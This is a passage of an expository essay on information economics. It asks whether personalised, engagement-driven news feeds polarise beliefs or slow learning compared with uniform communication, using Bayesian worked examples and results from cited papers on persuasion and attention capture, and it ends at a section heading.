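# Personalised versus uniform information in engagement-driven systems: effects on polarisation and learning

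## The question and the concepts it needs

Companies that run news apps, social networks, search engines and chatbots can send different people different information about the same fact, and many of them earn more the longer people stay. Researchers have argued for years over whether this tailoring pushes users' beliefs apart or slows their learning, compared with sending everyone the same information. Suppose a city has lowered the speed limit on its main roads, and the public doesn't yet know whether accidents fell as a result. Ana thinks they probably did, while Ben thinks they probably didn't. Both read the same free news app, whose owner earns advertising revenue for every minute they spend reading. The owner has the accident figures and, from months of clicks, a fair idea of what each of them expects the figures to show. What information will earn the owner the most from Ana and Ben,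 and what will each of them believe when they stop reading?

### Beliefs and signals

Economists call the fact in question the *state*. Here it is 1 if the lower limit cut accidents and 0 if it didn't. A user's *prior belief* is the probability she gives to state 1 before the app sends her anything, say 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. Users with the same prior belief make up one *user type*, so every user who starts at 0.8 is the same type as Ana, whatever their age or politics.

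A *signal* is any message whose chance of reaching the user depends on the true state. An article about fewer crashes at a busy junction is a signal because it is easier to write, and so more likely to reach the user, if the speed limit worked. The weather forecast is not a signal, since the app would carry it whether or not the limit worked.

*Engagement* is the time or attention that a user gives the system, and it is what the owner earns money from. In *Getting the Agent to Wait*, Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024) model a conflict between a sender who cares only about how long the user stays and a user who wants a good answer soon. Unlike a propagandist, the sender has no stake in which answer the user reaches, so he gains nothing if Ana believes in speed limits. One of the paper's examples is a lawyer who bills by the hour and therefore has a reason to delay.

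How far a signal moves someone depends on where she started. The tidiest way to see this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, written in odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so Ana's 0.8 is odds of 4 and Ben's 0.2 is odds of 1/4. For a signal $s$,

$$\frac{P(\text{state }1\mid s)}{P(\text{state }0\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid \text{state }1)}{P(s\mid \text{state }0)}\times\frac{P(\text{state }1)}{P(\text{state }0)}$$

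The left side is the user's odds after the signal, and the last fraction is her odds before it. The middle fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how much more likely the signal is in state 1 than in state 0.

Suppose the app would run the junction story with probability 0.6 if the limit worked and 0.2 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so Ana's odds rise from 4 to 12, a probability of about 0.92, and Ben's rise from 1/4 to 3/4, or about 0.43. Both updated correctly on the same story, but their probabilities are still on opposite sides of one half.

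Ben isn't being stubborn, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) illustrates why with a medical test. One person in a hundred has a condition, and the test comes out positive for 95 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who don't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19, but the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the odds after a positive result are 19 to 99 and the patient still probably doesn't have the condition. Psychologists call the mistake of ignoring the prior base-rate neglect.

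The story multiplied Ana's and Ben's odds by the same factor, so Ana's odds are still 16 times Ben's. The gap between their probabilities shrank from 0.60 to 0.49, but the ratio of their odds stays constant as long as both see the same signals and agree on how likely each signal is in each state. Saeedi and colleagues use this constant ratio to track the beliefs of a sender and a user who start out disagreeing. The ratio can change once Ana and Ben receive different streams.

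People can also learn from the absence of news. Suppose that in any given week the app would publish conclusive proof with probability one half if the limit worked, and could not publish such proof if it hadn't. A week without proof has a likelihood ratio of one half, so Ana's odds that the limit worked fall from 4 to 2 and her probability falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. A system that controls the timing of news therefore changes beliefs even while it withholds the news.

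All of this assumes that users know the rule by which the app picks its stories, and that the owner sticks to it. In Saeedi and colleagues' model, the sender commits to a rule in advance and the user allows for it when she reads. This is a demanding assumption, because a real reader may know next to nothing about how a feed chooses its articles. In that case the 0.6 and the 0.2 are her own guesses, and Ana's guesses may differ from Ben's.

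### Three ways of telling people

The owner could publish the accident figures to everybody today, which is called *full disclosure*. He could also send all his readers one stream of stories that reveals the answer slowly, with advertising revenue in mind. Or he could run two slow streams, one for Ana's type and one for Ben's, each designed around what that type already believes. Sending each type its own stream is called *personalised communication*.

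*Uniform communication* means that all users receive the same stream of signals. This definition covers both full disclosure and the slow common stream, even though they affect Ana and Ben very differently. Under full disclosure, they learn the answer immediately. Under the slow common stream, an owner who profits from their uncertainty decides when they learn it, and his only constraint is that he must use the same signals to delay them both.

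To isolate the effect of personalisation, a personalised stream must be compared with a common stream run with the same motive. Comparing it with full disclosure changes both the tailoring and the motive. Suppose Ana would learn the answer immediately under full disclosure but needs ten weeks with a stream made for her. Tailoring then seems to have delayed her by ten weeks. But if the same owner, barred from tailoring, would have run a common stream that took her eight weeks, tailoring added only two weeks and the pursuit of engagement added the other eight. If the common stream would have taken twelve weeks, tailoring saved her two, and the comparison with full disclosure got even the direction of the effect wrong. Full disclosure is still a useful benchmark for measuring how much users lose to engagement-seeking, with or without personalisation.

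Saeedi and colleagues liken personalised communication to social media news feeds and the common stream to mass media. They point out that newspapers and television also depend largely on engagement and advertising. Mass media are therefore not a neutral baseline, although they can look like one. For example, a newsreader who promises the accident figures "after the break" is delaying the same information for every viewer to earn advertising money.

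In theory, there is a fourth combination, in which a sender who only wants to inform tailors the message to each person, as a good tutor does. Tailoring adds nothing when the message is a yes-or-no fact that the sender already knows, because the same sentence teaches both Ana and Ben most quickly.

### Four outcomes that can move separately

"Is personalisation bad for people's beliefs?" combines several questions. One is about the *speed of learning*, which in the theory means the time a user spends with the system before she leaves. Saeedi and colleagues, for example, plot the share of users who have left by each date. This measure needs careful interpretation because a short stay can mean that the user got her answer or that she gave up.

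So *final accuracy* has to be measured separately, as the probability a user gives to the true state when she stops. If Ana leaves with a 0.92 belief that the limit worked, her final accuracy is 0.92 if it did and 0.08 if it didn't.

*Belief polarisation* means that users' beliefs about a fact or a policy move further apart. The natural measure is the change over time in the gap between the average beliefs of two types of user. A single survey can't establish it, because the disagreement it finds may be old. For political issues, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review from the Reuters Institute, Oxford's research centre for journalism, uses the term *ideological polarisation* for the degree to which people disagree.

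The same review distinguishes this from *affective polarisation*, which concerns people's feelings about the other side. Researchers measure it by asking people directly about those feelings. In *A prison of our own design*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) describes one long-running survey question: would you be displeased if your child married someone from the other party? Ben could change his mind completely about speed limits and still be displeased if his child married Ana's son.

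Of these concepts, people most often confuse accuracy and belief polarisation, which can even rise at the same time. Suppose the limit did cut accidents. Ana learns this for certain, while Ben ends where he began, at 0.2. The gap between them grows from 0.6 to 0.8, but the average probability they give to the truth also rises, from 0.5 to 0.6, and neither is worse informed than before. Suppose instead that an unlucky run of stories leaves both of them below 0.1. Their disagreement has almost disappeared, but both are nearly sure of something false. Someone who cares about civic peace and someone who cares about knowledge would rank these two outcomes in opposite orders.

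### Where the worry came from

The fear of personalised news predates today's feeds. In 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte looked forward to a "Daily Me", an online newspaper fitted to each reader's interests. Sunstein (2001), in *Democracy and the Internet*, used the phrase to warn about personalised news, citing services such as Zatso.com, where viewers ticked the kinds of story they wanted and received a personal newscast.

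Sunstein expected two kinds of harm. People would lose the shared experiences that newspapers and broadcasters had given them, along with chance encounters with subjects they wouldn't have chosen. And like-minded people who talked mostly to one another would adopt more extreme versions of their existing views, partly because they would hear mostly one side's arguments and partly because each would want to look good to the others. He called such a setting an echo chamber, a term he popularised in a book the same year. In his account, readers do the filtering themselves, and in a 2017 interview republished by Harvard Law School he still traced echo chambers to freedom of choice.

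Eli Pariser, an activist and internet entrepreneur, attributed the filtering to companies rather than readers. In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, he warned that personalised search results and feeds would create "a unique universe of information for each of us". The media scholar Bruns quotes the book's opening anecdote at length in *Filter bubble* (2019). In the spring of 2010, while oil was still pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One got investment information and the other got news, including links about the spill.

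It is a good story but a poor example, because Pariser describes the two women as much alike, both educated and left-leaning. Their results differed in topic, and neither woman was given an answer to suit her politics. His other story is a better example. He told an interviewer from WNYC Studios that he had deliberately befriended conservatives on Facebook to hear other views, and that they had disappeared from his feed because he clicked more often on progressive links.

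As Bruns complains, neither Sunstein nor Pariser defined his term very carefully, and later researchers have defined the terms in incompatible ways. The Reuters Institute uses "filter bubble" only for an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user. Bruns proposes a definition that doesn't mention algorithms, under which a filter bubble forms when people choose to communicate mainly with one another. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) uses "echo chamber" for both Sunstein's idea and Pariser's. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "filter bubbles" without contradicting each other.

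In Pariser's version, a company predicts from a user's past clicks what she will click on next, and shows her more of it. People tend to click on what suits them, so Ana's stream fills up with signals for state 1 and Ben's with signals for state 0. Their beliefs move apart and they lose their common ground, though neither asked for the filtering or can see it happening. Both also miss things they needed to know because, as Pariser put it in The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), what people are likely to click on isn't the same as what they need to know.

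That claim is a comparison, and Pariser was vague about the baseline. In the same interview he recalled having believed that Google showed everyone the same authoritative results, and he praised human editors who put the war in Afghanistan in front of readers who would never click on it. Such editors differ from a Facebook feed in two ways, since they show every reader the same stories and don't choose them by clicks. His complaint may be right about the clicks and wrong about the tailoring, or the reverse, and comparing feeds with editors can't show which.

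The claim also doesn't depend on anybody lying. The stock tips and the spill coverage could both have been entirely accurate. If tailoring divides people, it may do so by selecting and timing true messages, and there are limits to how far true messages can shift the beliefs of two people who reason correctly.

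## How far truthful information can drive people apart

Suppose Ana and Ben's app never publishes a false story and both readers apply Bayes' rule correctly. A true story can still suggest the wrong conclusion, such as an accurate report of one month with few accidents at a junction where accidents rose over the year. But both readers know this and allow for it. How far the app can push their beliefs apart then depends mostly on whether it sends them the same stories.

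### One message for both readers

A shared story multiplies Ana's odds and Ben's odds on a yes-or-no question by the same factor, so it can't raise one and lower the other. *Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) extends this result to questions with more than two ordered answers, such as how many accidents the limit prevented. In the paper, two people polarise only if, for every threshold (more than ten accidents, more than twenty, and so on), the person with the higher estimate comes to think exceeding it more likely and the other comes to think it less likely. This can't happen if both use Bayes' rule and agree on how likely each message is under each answer.

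People whose beliefs move in the same direction can still end up further apart. Suppose a doubter gives state 1 a probability of 0.05, an undecided reader gives it 0.5, and both read a report that points to the true state 75 per cent of the time. The report multiplies their odds on state 1 by 3 if it favours state 1 and by 1/3 if it favours state 0.

| | Before | Report favours state 1 | Report favours state 0 |
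|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Undecided reader | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gap | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

The gap widens in the middle column because tripling the odds moves a probability a long way from one half and only a little from near zero. There is a ceiling on this, though. The ratio of the two readers' odds stays at 19 whatever they read together, and for a fixed ratio $R$ the gap is largest when the readers sit equally far on either side of one half, where it equals

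$$\frac{\sqrt{R}-1}{\sqrt{R}+1}$$

For the doubter and the undecided reader, the maximum gap is 0.63, so the report in the table moves them almost as far apart as shared evidence on this question can. For Ana and Ben, whose odds have a ratio of 16, the maximum is 0.60. They are already that far apart, so any informative story about the speed limit that they both read must bring them closer together.

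Before they open the report, the doubter thinks it will favour state 1 with probability 0.275 and so expects a gap of about 0.34 between their beliefs afterwards. The undecided reader thinks the two results are equally likely and expects a gap of about 0.42. Both figures are below the current gap of 0.45, so both readers expect to disagree less after reading the report, although one of the two possible results would make them disagree more.

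This is an instance of a theorem that Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove in *Information Validates the Prior* for pairs of people with different priors. Each person expects a more informative signal to bring the other's belief, on average, closer to her own present belief. One signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second. Here the doubter expects the undecided reader to drop from 0.5 to about 0.39, and the undecided reader expects the doubter to rise from 0.05 to about 0.08. With a report that is right 90 per cent of the time, the gap each reader expects between the other's belief and her own present belief shrinks further, to about 0.16 for the doubter and 0.34 for the undecided reader. With conclusive proof both gaps are zero, though the two readers still disagree about what the proof will show.

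These are the readers' own expectations, and both readers may be wrong. An editor who knows that the state is 1 expects the 75 per cent report to point to 1 three times in four. The editor therefore expects an average gap of about 0.52, which is wider than the gap at the start. In the same way, a company that holds the accident figures can foresee a widening gap that neither reader expects.

The theorem also needs two ordering conditions. As the answers go from low to high, the ratio of the higher reader's prior to the lower reader's must never fall, and it must be possible to rank the messages so that higher-ranked ones become relatively more likely as the answer rises. Both conditions always hold when there are only two answers, but the second can fail when there are three, as a counterexample from Kartik and colleagues shows, adapted here to the speed limit. Suppose accidents may have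 risen, stayed level or fallen. Ben is almost sure that they rose, while Ana gives a rise a probability of only 1 per cent and splits the rest evenly between level and fallen. Both then read a report proving that the number of accidents changed, but not in which direction. Ana is now 98 per cent sure that accidents fell. She has moved away from Ben, who could have predicted both the report and its effect on her. But they haven't polarised in Baliga and colleagues' strict sense, because Ana's probability of a rise has also gone up, from 1 per cent to 2.

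### When the same evidence points two ways

The same-direction result depends on Ana and Ben agreeing about what a message means. People often disagree about this, and they can do so without being biased. In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) revisit a 1991 experiment on nuclear deterrence by the psychologist Scott Plous. His subjects read about a real incident in which a false alarm put American forces on heightened alert for three minutes before officials caught the error. Both supporters and opponents of deterrence came away more convinced of their own position. Plous concluded that they were interpreting the evidence to fit their existing views.

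But the article bears both on whether deterrence is safe and on whether that safety depends more on warning systems that never fail or on safeguards that catch the failures. Someone who trusts safeguards should find the story reassuring, and someone who thinks breakdowns matter more should find it alarming. That explains why two individuals might move in opposite directions, but not why supporters as a group moved one way and opponents the other. Benoît and Dubra argue that most of the subjects already knew about the incident. The people who trusted safeguards had probably become supporters by reading earlier evidence of the same kind, so one more near miss strengthened each group's existing view.

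Unlike an explanation based on simple bias, their model predicts that groups should polarise when new evidence resembles the evidence on which they formed their views, but not when it is unfamiliar, because there is then no reason for people's reactions to line up with their starting positions. If they are right, an experiment in which people diverge after reading the same text does not by itself show that anybody reasoned badly. In their model, everyone starts from a common prior before receiving private information, and beliefs eventually converge, though the population may keep polarising for a while first.

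A side question can split people on one issue. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) shows that a single public signal can also push two people apart on two issues at once, without either issue being a side question to the other. In the paper's example, two readers don't know which policy is best on the economy or which is best on immigration, and each issue has a liberal and a conservative answer. Reader L leans liberal on both issues, and reader H leans conservative on both. They then learn that the best answers are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which.

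| Right answer | L before | L after | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal on the economy only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Liberal on immigration only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

Adding the first two rows gives L's belief about the economy alone, which rises from 5/8 liberal to 3/4. H's belief falls from 3/8 to 1/4. By symmetry the same happens on immigration, so the gap on each issue doubles from 1/4 to 1/2.

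L and H agree on how likely the news is in each of the four rows, but the same-direction result does not apply to them because they disagree on how likely it is given the answer on one issue. L thinks the chance that the answers match is 3/5 if the liberal economic policy is right, because he expects the liberal immigration policy to be right too, but only 1/3 if the conservative economic policy is right. For L, news of a match is therefore evidence for the liberal side, with a likelihood ratio of 9/5. For H the figures are reversed, so the same news is equally strong evidence for the conservative side.

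This divergence has limits. L has become more confident that the liberal answer is right on both issues, but his probability that the conservative answer is right on both has also doubled, from 1/8 to 1/4. Danenberg proves that no single signal can make two people diverge on every combination of issues as well as on each issue separately. If L and H had instead learned that the answers did not match, both would have ended at one half on each issue and no longer disagreed. Beforehand, each gives a match a probability of one half, so each expects an average gap of 1/4, the same as the gap they started with.

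When each of two issues has two possible answers, news that the correct answers match is essentially the only public news that can keep people apart on both issues permanently, however many further signals of the same kind they receive. More generally, the news has to link the issues while leaving open which side is right. Danenberg suggests that this fits the history of American politics, in which positions on different issues have become more tightly bundled as the parties have moved apart. But when voters learn that politicians who favour low taxes also tend to favour strict immigration rules, they learn how opinions cluster. The example requires evidence that the *correct* answers cluster, which is much harder to find.

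### Different messages for different readers

An app that can send readers separate messages does not need such special evidence to drive them apart. If two readers start with the same prior and neither sees what the other receives, any later disagreement must come from their messages, which isolates the effect of addressing them separately.

The app can't leave one reader certain of state 1 and the other certain of state 0. A reader who updates correctly becomes certain only on conclusive evidence, and there can't be conclusive evidence for both states. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) treats this as one case of a limit derived from Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Aumann proved that people with a common prior can't hold different beliefs if those beliefs are common knowledge between them (each knows what the other believes, knows that the other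 knows, and so on).

Less extreme disagreement is possible, but there is a limit to how often an app can produce it. Suppose both readers start at one half and each ends at either 0.8 or 0.2. A reader who updates correctly will then lean the wrong way 20 per cent of the time. Whenever the two readers hold opposite beliefs, one of them is leaning the wrong way, so they can hold opposite beliefs at most 20 + 20 = 40 per cent of the time, however the app arranges their messages. For beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, the maximum is 20 per cent. For 2/3 and 1/3 it is two thirds, so weak evidence can make people disagree more often than strong evidence can. Arieli and colleagues show that the app can reach these maximums.

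For large gaps in general there is an exact formula. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, credit it to Krzysztof Burdzy and Soumik Pal and give a new proof. If two people share a prior and see different true information, the probability that their beliefs end up at least $\delta$ apart, for any $\delta$ above one half, can be no higher than

$$\frac{2(1-\delta)}{2-\delta}$$

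A gap of 0.8 or more can therefore occur at most a third of the time, and a gap of 0.9 or more at most 18 per cent of the time. The average gap can't exceed one half.

This limit weakens quickly as the audience grows if one looks only at the two most distant members. For $n$ people, Cichomski and Osękowski replace the 2 at the front of the formula with $n$, capping the probability at 1. With six readers, some pair can be made practically certain to end up at least 0.8 apart. But one badly misled reader among thousands can produce a wide gap, so the widest gap is a poor measure of how divided an audience is. The variance of beliefs, which is the average squared distance from the audience's mean belief, takes everyone into account.

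Arieli and Babichenko (2022), in *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, worked out how large this variance can be on average. If the number of users is even and all of them start from the same prior $\mu$, the most divisive policy is remarkably crude. The sender tells half of them the whole truth and the other half nothing. The uninformed half stays at $\mu$. The informed half goes to 1 with probability $\mu$ and to 0 with probability $1-\mu$. Two equal groups at a distance $d$ have a variance of $d^2/4$, so the expected variance is

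$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)^2+(1-\mu)\mu^2}{4}=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{4}$$

At $\mu=1/2$, the two halves of the audience always end up with beliefs exactly 1/2 apart, and the formula gives a variance of 1/16. If a sender could fully persuade one half of one answer and the other half of the opposite answer, the variance would be 1/4, so correct updating lowers the maximum variance by three quarters.

Why can't a subtler mixture of hints do better? In their proof Arieli and Babichenko let $A$ stand for the average squared belief, taken over all users and everything that might happen. It measures how much the audience has learned. For $\mu=1/2$ they show that the expected variance is at most

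$$3A-4A^2-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

This bound is zero both when nobody learns anything ($A=1/4$) and when everybody learns the truth ($A=1/2$). It peaks at 1/16 halfway between, at $A=3/8$. At first, information spreads beliefs out from the common prior. But true information pulls everyone it reaches towards the same answer, so beyond the halfway point more of it brings beliefs back together. An odd number of users complicates this slightly. With three users and a prior of one half, a sender who tells some users everything and the rest nothing can achieve at most 1/18. The sender can achieve slightly more, 14/243, by telling one user the truth and giving each of the other two a partial hint.

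In this most divided audience, nobody believes anything false or knows less than before. When the prior is one half, the average probability that users give to the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Unequal access to the truth is enough to divide people, even when no message is false. The informed half could end the split by talking to the uninformed half, if the uninformed trusted them.

These ceilings apply only to people who start with the same prior. Ana and Ben don't, so proof shown only to Ana can leave them 0.8 apart. The app could also use true stories to drive Ben towards zero, but if the limit worked, this would rarely succeed. A stream that multiplies his odds against the limit by $k$ has to be $k$ times as likely when the limit failed as when it worked. Since no probability exceeds 1, such a stream can reach him at most one time in $k$ if the limit worked. To take Ben from 0.2 down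 to 0.05, the app must multiply his odds against by 4.75, so it can succeed at most 21 per cent of the time, and to take him down to 0.01 at most 4 per cent. The app can keep Ben ignorant much more reliably than it can mislead him, but it needs a stream that would look the same whether or not the limit worked. Otherwise, he could learn from what was missing. This does not show that a company paid for attention would want to keep him ignorant.

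Unequal access to information can also result from readers' own choices rather than the company's. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) gives an example in which two readers initially assign state 1 probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Both receive the same two-part report and earn 1 for guessing the state correctly. The first part is free to read and is right 60 per cent of the time. The second is right 80 per cent of the time, but reading it takes effort worth 0.1. Suppose the first part favours state 1 and the second favours state 0. After the first part, the readers' probabilities are 0.78 and 0.39. The second part could easily change the guess of the reader at 0.39, so it is worth about 0.19 to her. She reads it, and her probability falls to 0.14. It is worth only about 0.02 to the other reader, because even bad news would leave him close to one half, so he stops. The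 gap between them has grown from 0.40 to 0.64. If he had read the second part too, his probability would have fallen to about 0.47 and the gap would have been only 0.33. To an observer who knows that both received the full report, he would seem to be ignoring inconvenient evidence.

### When readers get the updating wrong

Real readers depart from Bayes' rule in several ways, some of which remove the limits. The best known is confirmation bias. In Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's model, which Vaccari summarises, a person who favours one answer sometimes misreads evidence against it as evidence for it, without noticing. Ana and Ben could then read the same story as support for opposite answers, and they would no longer share a likelihood ratio that moves their beliefs in the same direction.

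A related bias affects which messages people believe. In the experiment reported in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), subjects answered factual questions, received messages about the answers and judged how likely each message was to be true. They put more trust in messages that favoured their own party, and were more likely to revise their answers in that direction. When the analysis held trust in each message constant, the estimated difference in revisions fell from about 0.12 to 0.02. This suggests that people revise their beliefs roughly in line with how much they trust a message, and that the bias lies in that trust. Beliefs can therefore polarise even when a message carries no information, as long as it reminds people of what they would like to be true.

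Baliga and colleagues propose a different departure, in which people dislike not knowing the odds and so hedge their predictions. A shared signal can move two such people in opposite directions, but only if it is middling. The strongest evidence for either answer still moves them the same way.

The most important mistake people make with personalised feeds is probably *selection neglect*, which means taking the stories they see at face value and ignoring those that were filtered out. Suppose the speed limit did not work. One story about it breaks every day, and each story points to the truth with probability 0.6. In ten days there are four stories in favour of the limit and six against, all genuine. Ana's feed shows her only the favourable ones and Ben's shows him only the unfavourable ones. If both understand this, they can infer from each day without a story what the other saw. Ana's belief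 that the limit worked then falls from 0.8 to 0.64 and Ben's from 0.2 to 0.10, just as if they had seen all ten stories. If both ignore the days without a story, Ana's belief rises to 0.95 and Ben's falls to 0.02, so the same ten stories leave them 0.93 apart instead of 0.54.

Even a smaller mistake than ignoring silence completely can drive people apart. In *Learning from Shared News*, Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2022) study people who get some of their news from friends, including a few who pass on only stories that favour one side. People know which friends do this but slightly underestimate how often those friends have news, so they read too little into their silence. Without this error, selective sharing would never systematically mislead anyone. But if individual stories are unreliable enough, even a small error eventually makes a person with more one-sided friends on one side than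 the other certain of whatever that side favours, true or not. Two people whose friends lean opposite ways then end up at opposite extremes. If the stories are reliable enough, both learn the truth. Making stories more reliable can still increase polarisation for a time, because some of the people who were wrong together start to get the answer right while others stay wrong.

Bowen and colleagues also simulate American opinion on climate change. In 1997, 46 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans thought that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2021, 82 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans thought so. In the simulation, a modest misperception and a slight imbalance among friends are enough to produce this kind of split. Selection neglect is therefore a possible cause, but fitting the trend doesn't rule out others, such as cues from party leaders. Bowen and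 colleagues find similar effects when the filter is a news feed whose algorithm users misunderstand.

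## Why a system paid for attention releases information slowly

The owner of Ana and Ben's app earns money while they read and stops earning once they have their answer and leave. What he would do with the accident figures is easiest to see with a reader who leans neither way, such as Carla, who puts the probability that the lower limit worked at one half. Her street is holding a postal vote on adopting it, and she wants to vote yes only if it cuts accidents. She wants to settle the question soon, but the owner wants her to keep reading. She can close the app at any moment and vote on what she knows.

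### What keeps a reader waiting

Say that a correct vote is worth 1 to Carla and a wrong one 0, and that she discounts the future at a rate $\delta$, so that a benefit $t$ weeks away is worth $e^{-\delta t}$ to her now. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability she gives to state 1 at date $t$, and $\tau$ the date at which she leaves. In the model that Saeedi and colleagues use, the owner can send any stream of true signals he likes, provided that at every date $t$ at which she is still reading,

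$$E\left[e^{-\delta(\tau-t)}\max(\mu_\tau,1-\mu_\tau)\,\middle|\,\tau>t\right]\;\geq\;\max(\mu_t,1-\mu_t)$$

The right side is what Carla gets by leaving now and voting for the answer she thinks is more likely. The left side is what she expects to get by staying, discounted for the delay. If the left side falls below the right, she leaves.

The owner's simplest plan is to publish nothing until a promised date $T$ and then publish everything. Leaving at once is worth 1/2 to Carla and waiting is worth $e^{-\delta T}$, so the latest date he can promise without her leaving is $\ln 2/\delta$. With $\delta=0.25$, that is about 2.8 weeks.

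He can keep her longer by not telling her when the truth will come out. Suppose it arrives at a constant rate $\lambda$, so that the chance of it arriving in the next hour is the same however long she has waited. Waiting is then worth $\lambda/(\lambda+\delta)$ to her. She will wait only if this is at least 1/2, so the slowest rate she will accept is $\delta$, which makes her average wait $1/\delta$, or 4 weeks.

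Carla accepts a longer average wait when its length is random. A certain wait of four weeks would be worth only $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and she would refuse it, but a random wait with the same average is worth 0.5. An answer that comes in the first few days is worth nearly 1. An answer that comes after three months is worth almost nothing, and its value can't fall below zero, so delaying it another month makes little difference to her. Early answers therefore raise the average value by more than late ones lower it. Half of all readers in Carla's position have their answer within 2.8 weeks, and about 14 per cent are still waiting after eight.

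Releasing the truth at a constant rate spreads the waiting time as far as the owner can while meeting the constraint at every date. Suppose the owner instead told her everything immediately with probability one half and otherwise never. At the outset that would be worth exactly 1/2 to her, and on paper the average wait would be infinite. But once the first moment passed without an answer, she would know that none was coming and leave. With a constant rate, her prospects are the same as on the first day, however long she has waited. Silence also doesn't change her belief about whether the limit worked, since the truth is equally likely to arrive in any week whether it did or not.

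This assumes the owner values a minute of reading next month as much as a minute today. If he discounts future revenue at a rate $\rho$, a reader who stays until $\tau$ earns him $(1-e^{-\rho\tau})/\rho$. With Carla's $\delta$ still at 0.25, the two plans compare as follows.

| Owner's discount rate | Revenue from a fixed date | Revenue from random arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 4.00 |
| 0.10 | 2.42 | 2.86 |
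| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

The plans are equally good for the owner when he is exactly as impatient as his reader. If he is more impatient than she is, he places little value on the later weeks of gradual disclosure and doesn't want to risk losing her in the first few days. He does best by staying silent and then disclosing everything on the last date she will accept. Saeedi and colleagues show this for a sender and a user who share a prior. Disclosure is gradual when the user is the more impatient of the two, and late and abrupt when the sender is. Even when disclosure is gradual, each reader gets the truth all at once, but the share of readers who have it rises week by week.

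### Other costs and other kinds of revenue

The argument also holds without discounting. *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) assumes that each period of waiting lowers the user's payoff by a fixed amount $c$, and that the owner's revenue is any increasing function of the time she spends. Let $\phi(\mu)$ be how much better off the user would be if she learned the truth now instead of acting on her current belief $\mu$. Starting from $\mu_0$, she will wait at most $\phi(\mu_0)/c$ periods on average, because she would lose more by waiting longer than the answer is worth. Every plan that is best for the owner keeps her waiting exactly that long on average, so she has no net gain, even if her attention is worth far more to him than she loses by giving it.

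How the owner spreads the wait around that average depends on his revenue. Koh and Sanguanmoo solve this fully when there are two answers and two actions, or when the user starts out as uncertain as she can be. If each extra period earns him less than the one before, he sets a fixed date for revealing the truth. If each earns more, he gives her a constant chance of learning the truth in every period. Marketing researchers often assume a mixed pattern, in which people ignore an advert the first few times, then respond strongly, then tire of it. The best plan then starts with a constant chance of disclosure. A user still waiting at a certain point hears nothing more until a final date, when she learns everything. Saeedi and colleagues' comparison of patience follows the same logic, because it depends on whether the owner's revenue levels off faster than the user's losses from delay.

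Koh and Sanguanmoo interpret their general solution as a schedule of adverts that the user can't skip. She learns nothing while an advert runs. When it ends, she either learns the whole truth or sees another advert that she is only just willing to sit through. She can't recover the time she has already spent, so it doesn't affect her decision to stay. An unlucky user can therefore spend far more time on adverts than the answer was worth to her, without making a mistake.

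The less sure a reader is, the more the answer is worth to her and the longer she will stay for it, so the owner has reason to preserve her uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an owner can produce any achievable pattern of leaving times with a plan under which users learn the full truth when they leave and never become more certain while they wait. Carla's belief is already at one half, so she can't become less sure, but a reader who arrives leaning towards one answer can.

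Some senders also care what the user decides. A law firm, for example, may bill by the hour and take a further fee if it wins. When there are two possible answers and two possible actions, and the sender's total income is the sum of the two kinds, Koh and Sanguanmoo find that one of two strategies is best. The sender can ignore what the user decides and seek only attention, in which case the user eventually learns the truth. Or the sender can stay silent until a fixed date and then send a single slanted message, just informative enough to have justified the wait. A long campaign that mixes delay with slanted messages never earns the sender more.

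### Promises that the owner would like to break

If the owner promises to release the information on a fixed date, Carla will be as uncertain on that day as she was at the start, and still willing to wait. The owner would therefore earn more by apologising and naming a new date. If Carla expects this, she won't wait in the first place.

*Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies this problem with an adviser who wants a decision-maker to act later than she otherwise would. The best way to make her wait is to commit to full disclosure after a delay. If the adviser can't commit, she will believe his promise of full disclosure only when his interests are close to hers. Otherwise he has to release the information gradually.

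Koh and Sanguanmoo show how an untrusted owner who cares only about attention can use partial hints to keep a user waiting as long as a trusted owner could. In their example, the user gives state 1 a probability of 1/3, and she loses 1 if she decides wrongly and 1/9 for each period she waits. If she decides now, she will be wrong a third of the time, so the truth is worth 1/3 to her and she will wait three periods for it. An owner who can commit to revealing the truth in period 3 says nothing before then. An owner who can't commit sends a hint in period 1 that moves her belief to either 2/9 or 7/9, another in period 2 that moves it to 1/9 or 8/9, and the truth in period 3.

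After the first hint, she would be wrong 2/9 of the time if she left, and waiting the two remaining periods would lower her payoff by 2/9. After the second, both figures are 1/9. At each stage she is only just willing to stay for as long as the owner has promised, so she would leave if he tried to add a period. He can't take a hint back to restore her earlier uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that every optimal plan has a version that works like this, so the owner loses nothing by being unable to commit. An outsider can therefore infer little about the owner's patience from the slow release of hints, since the reason may be that readers don't trust his promises.

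### When attention is limited

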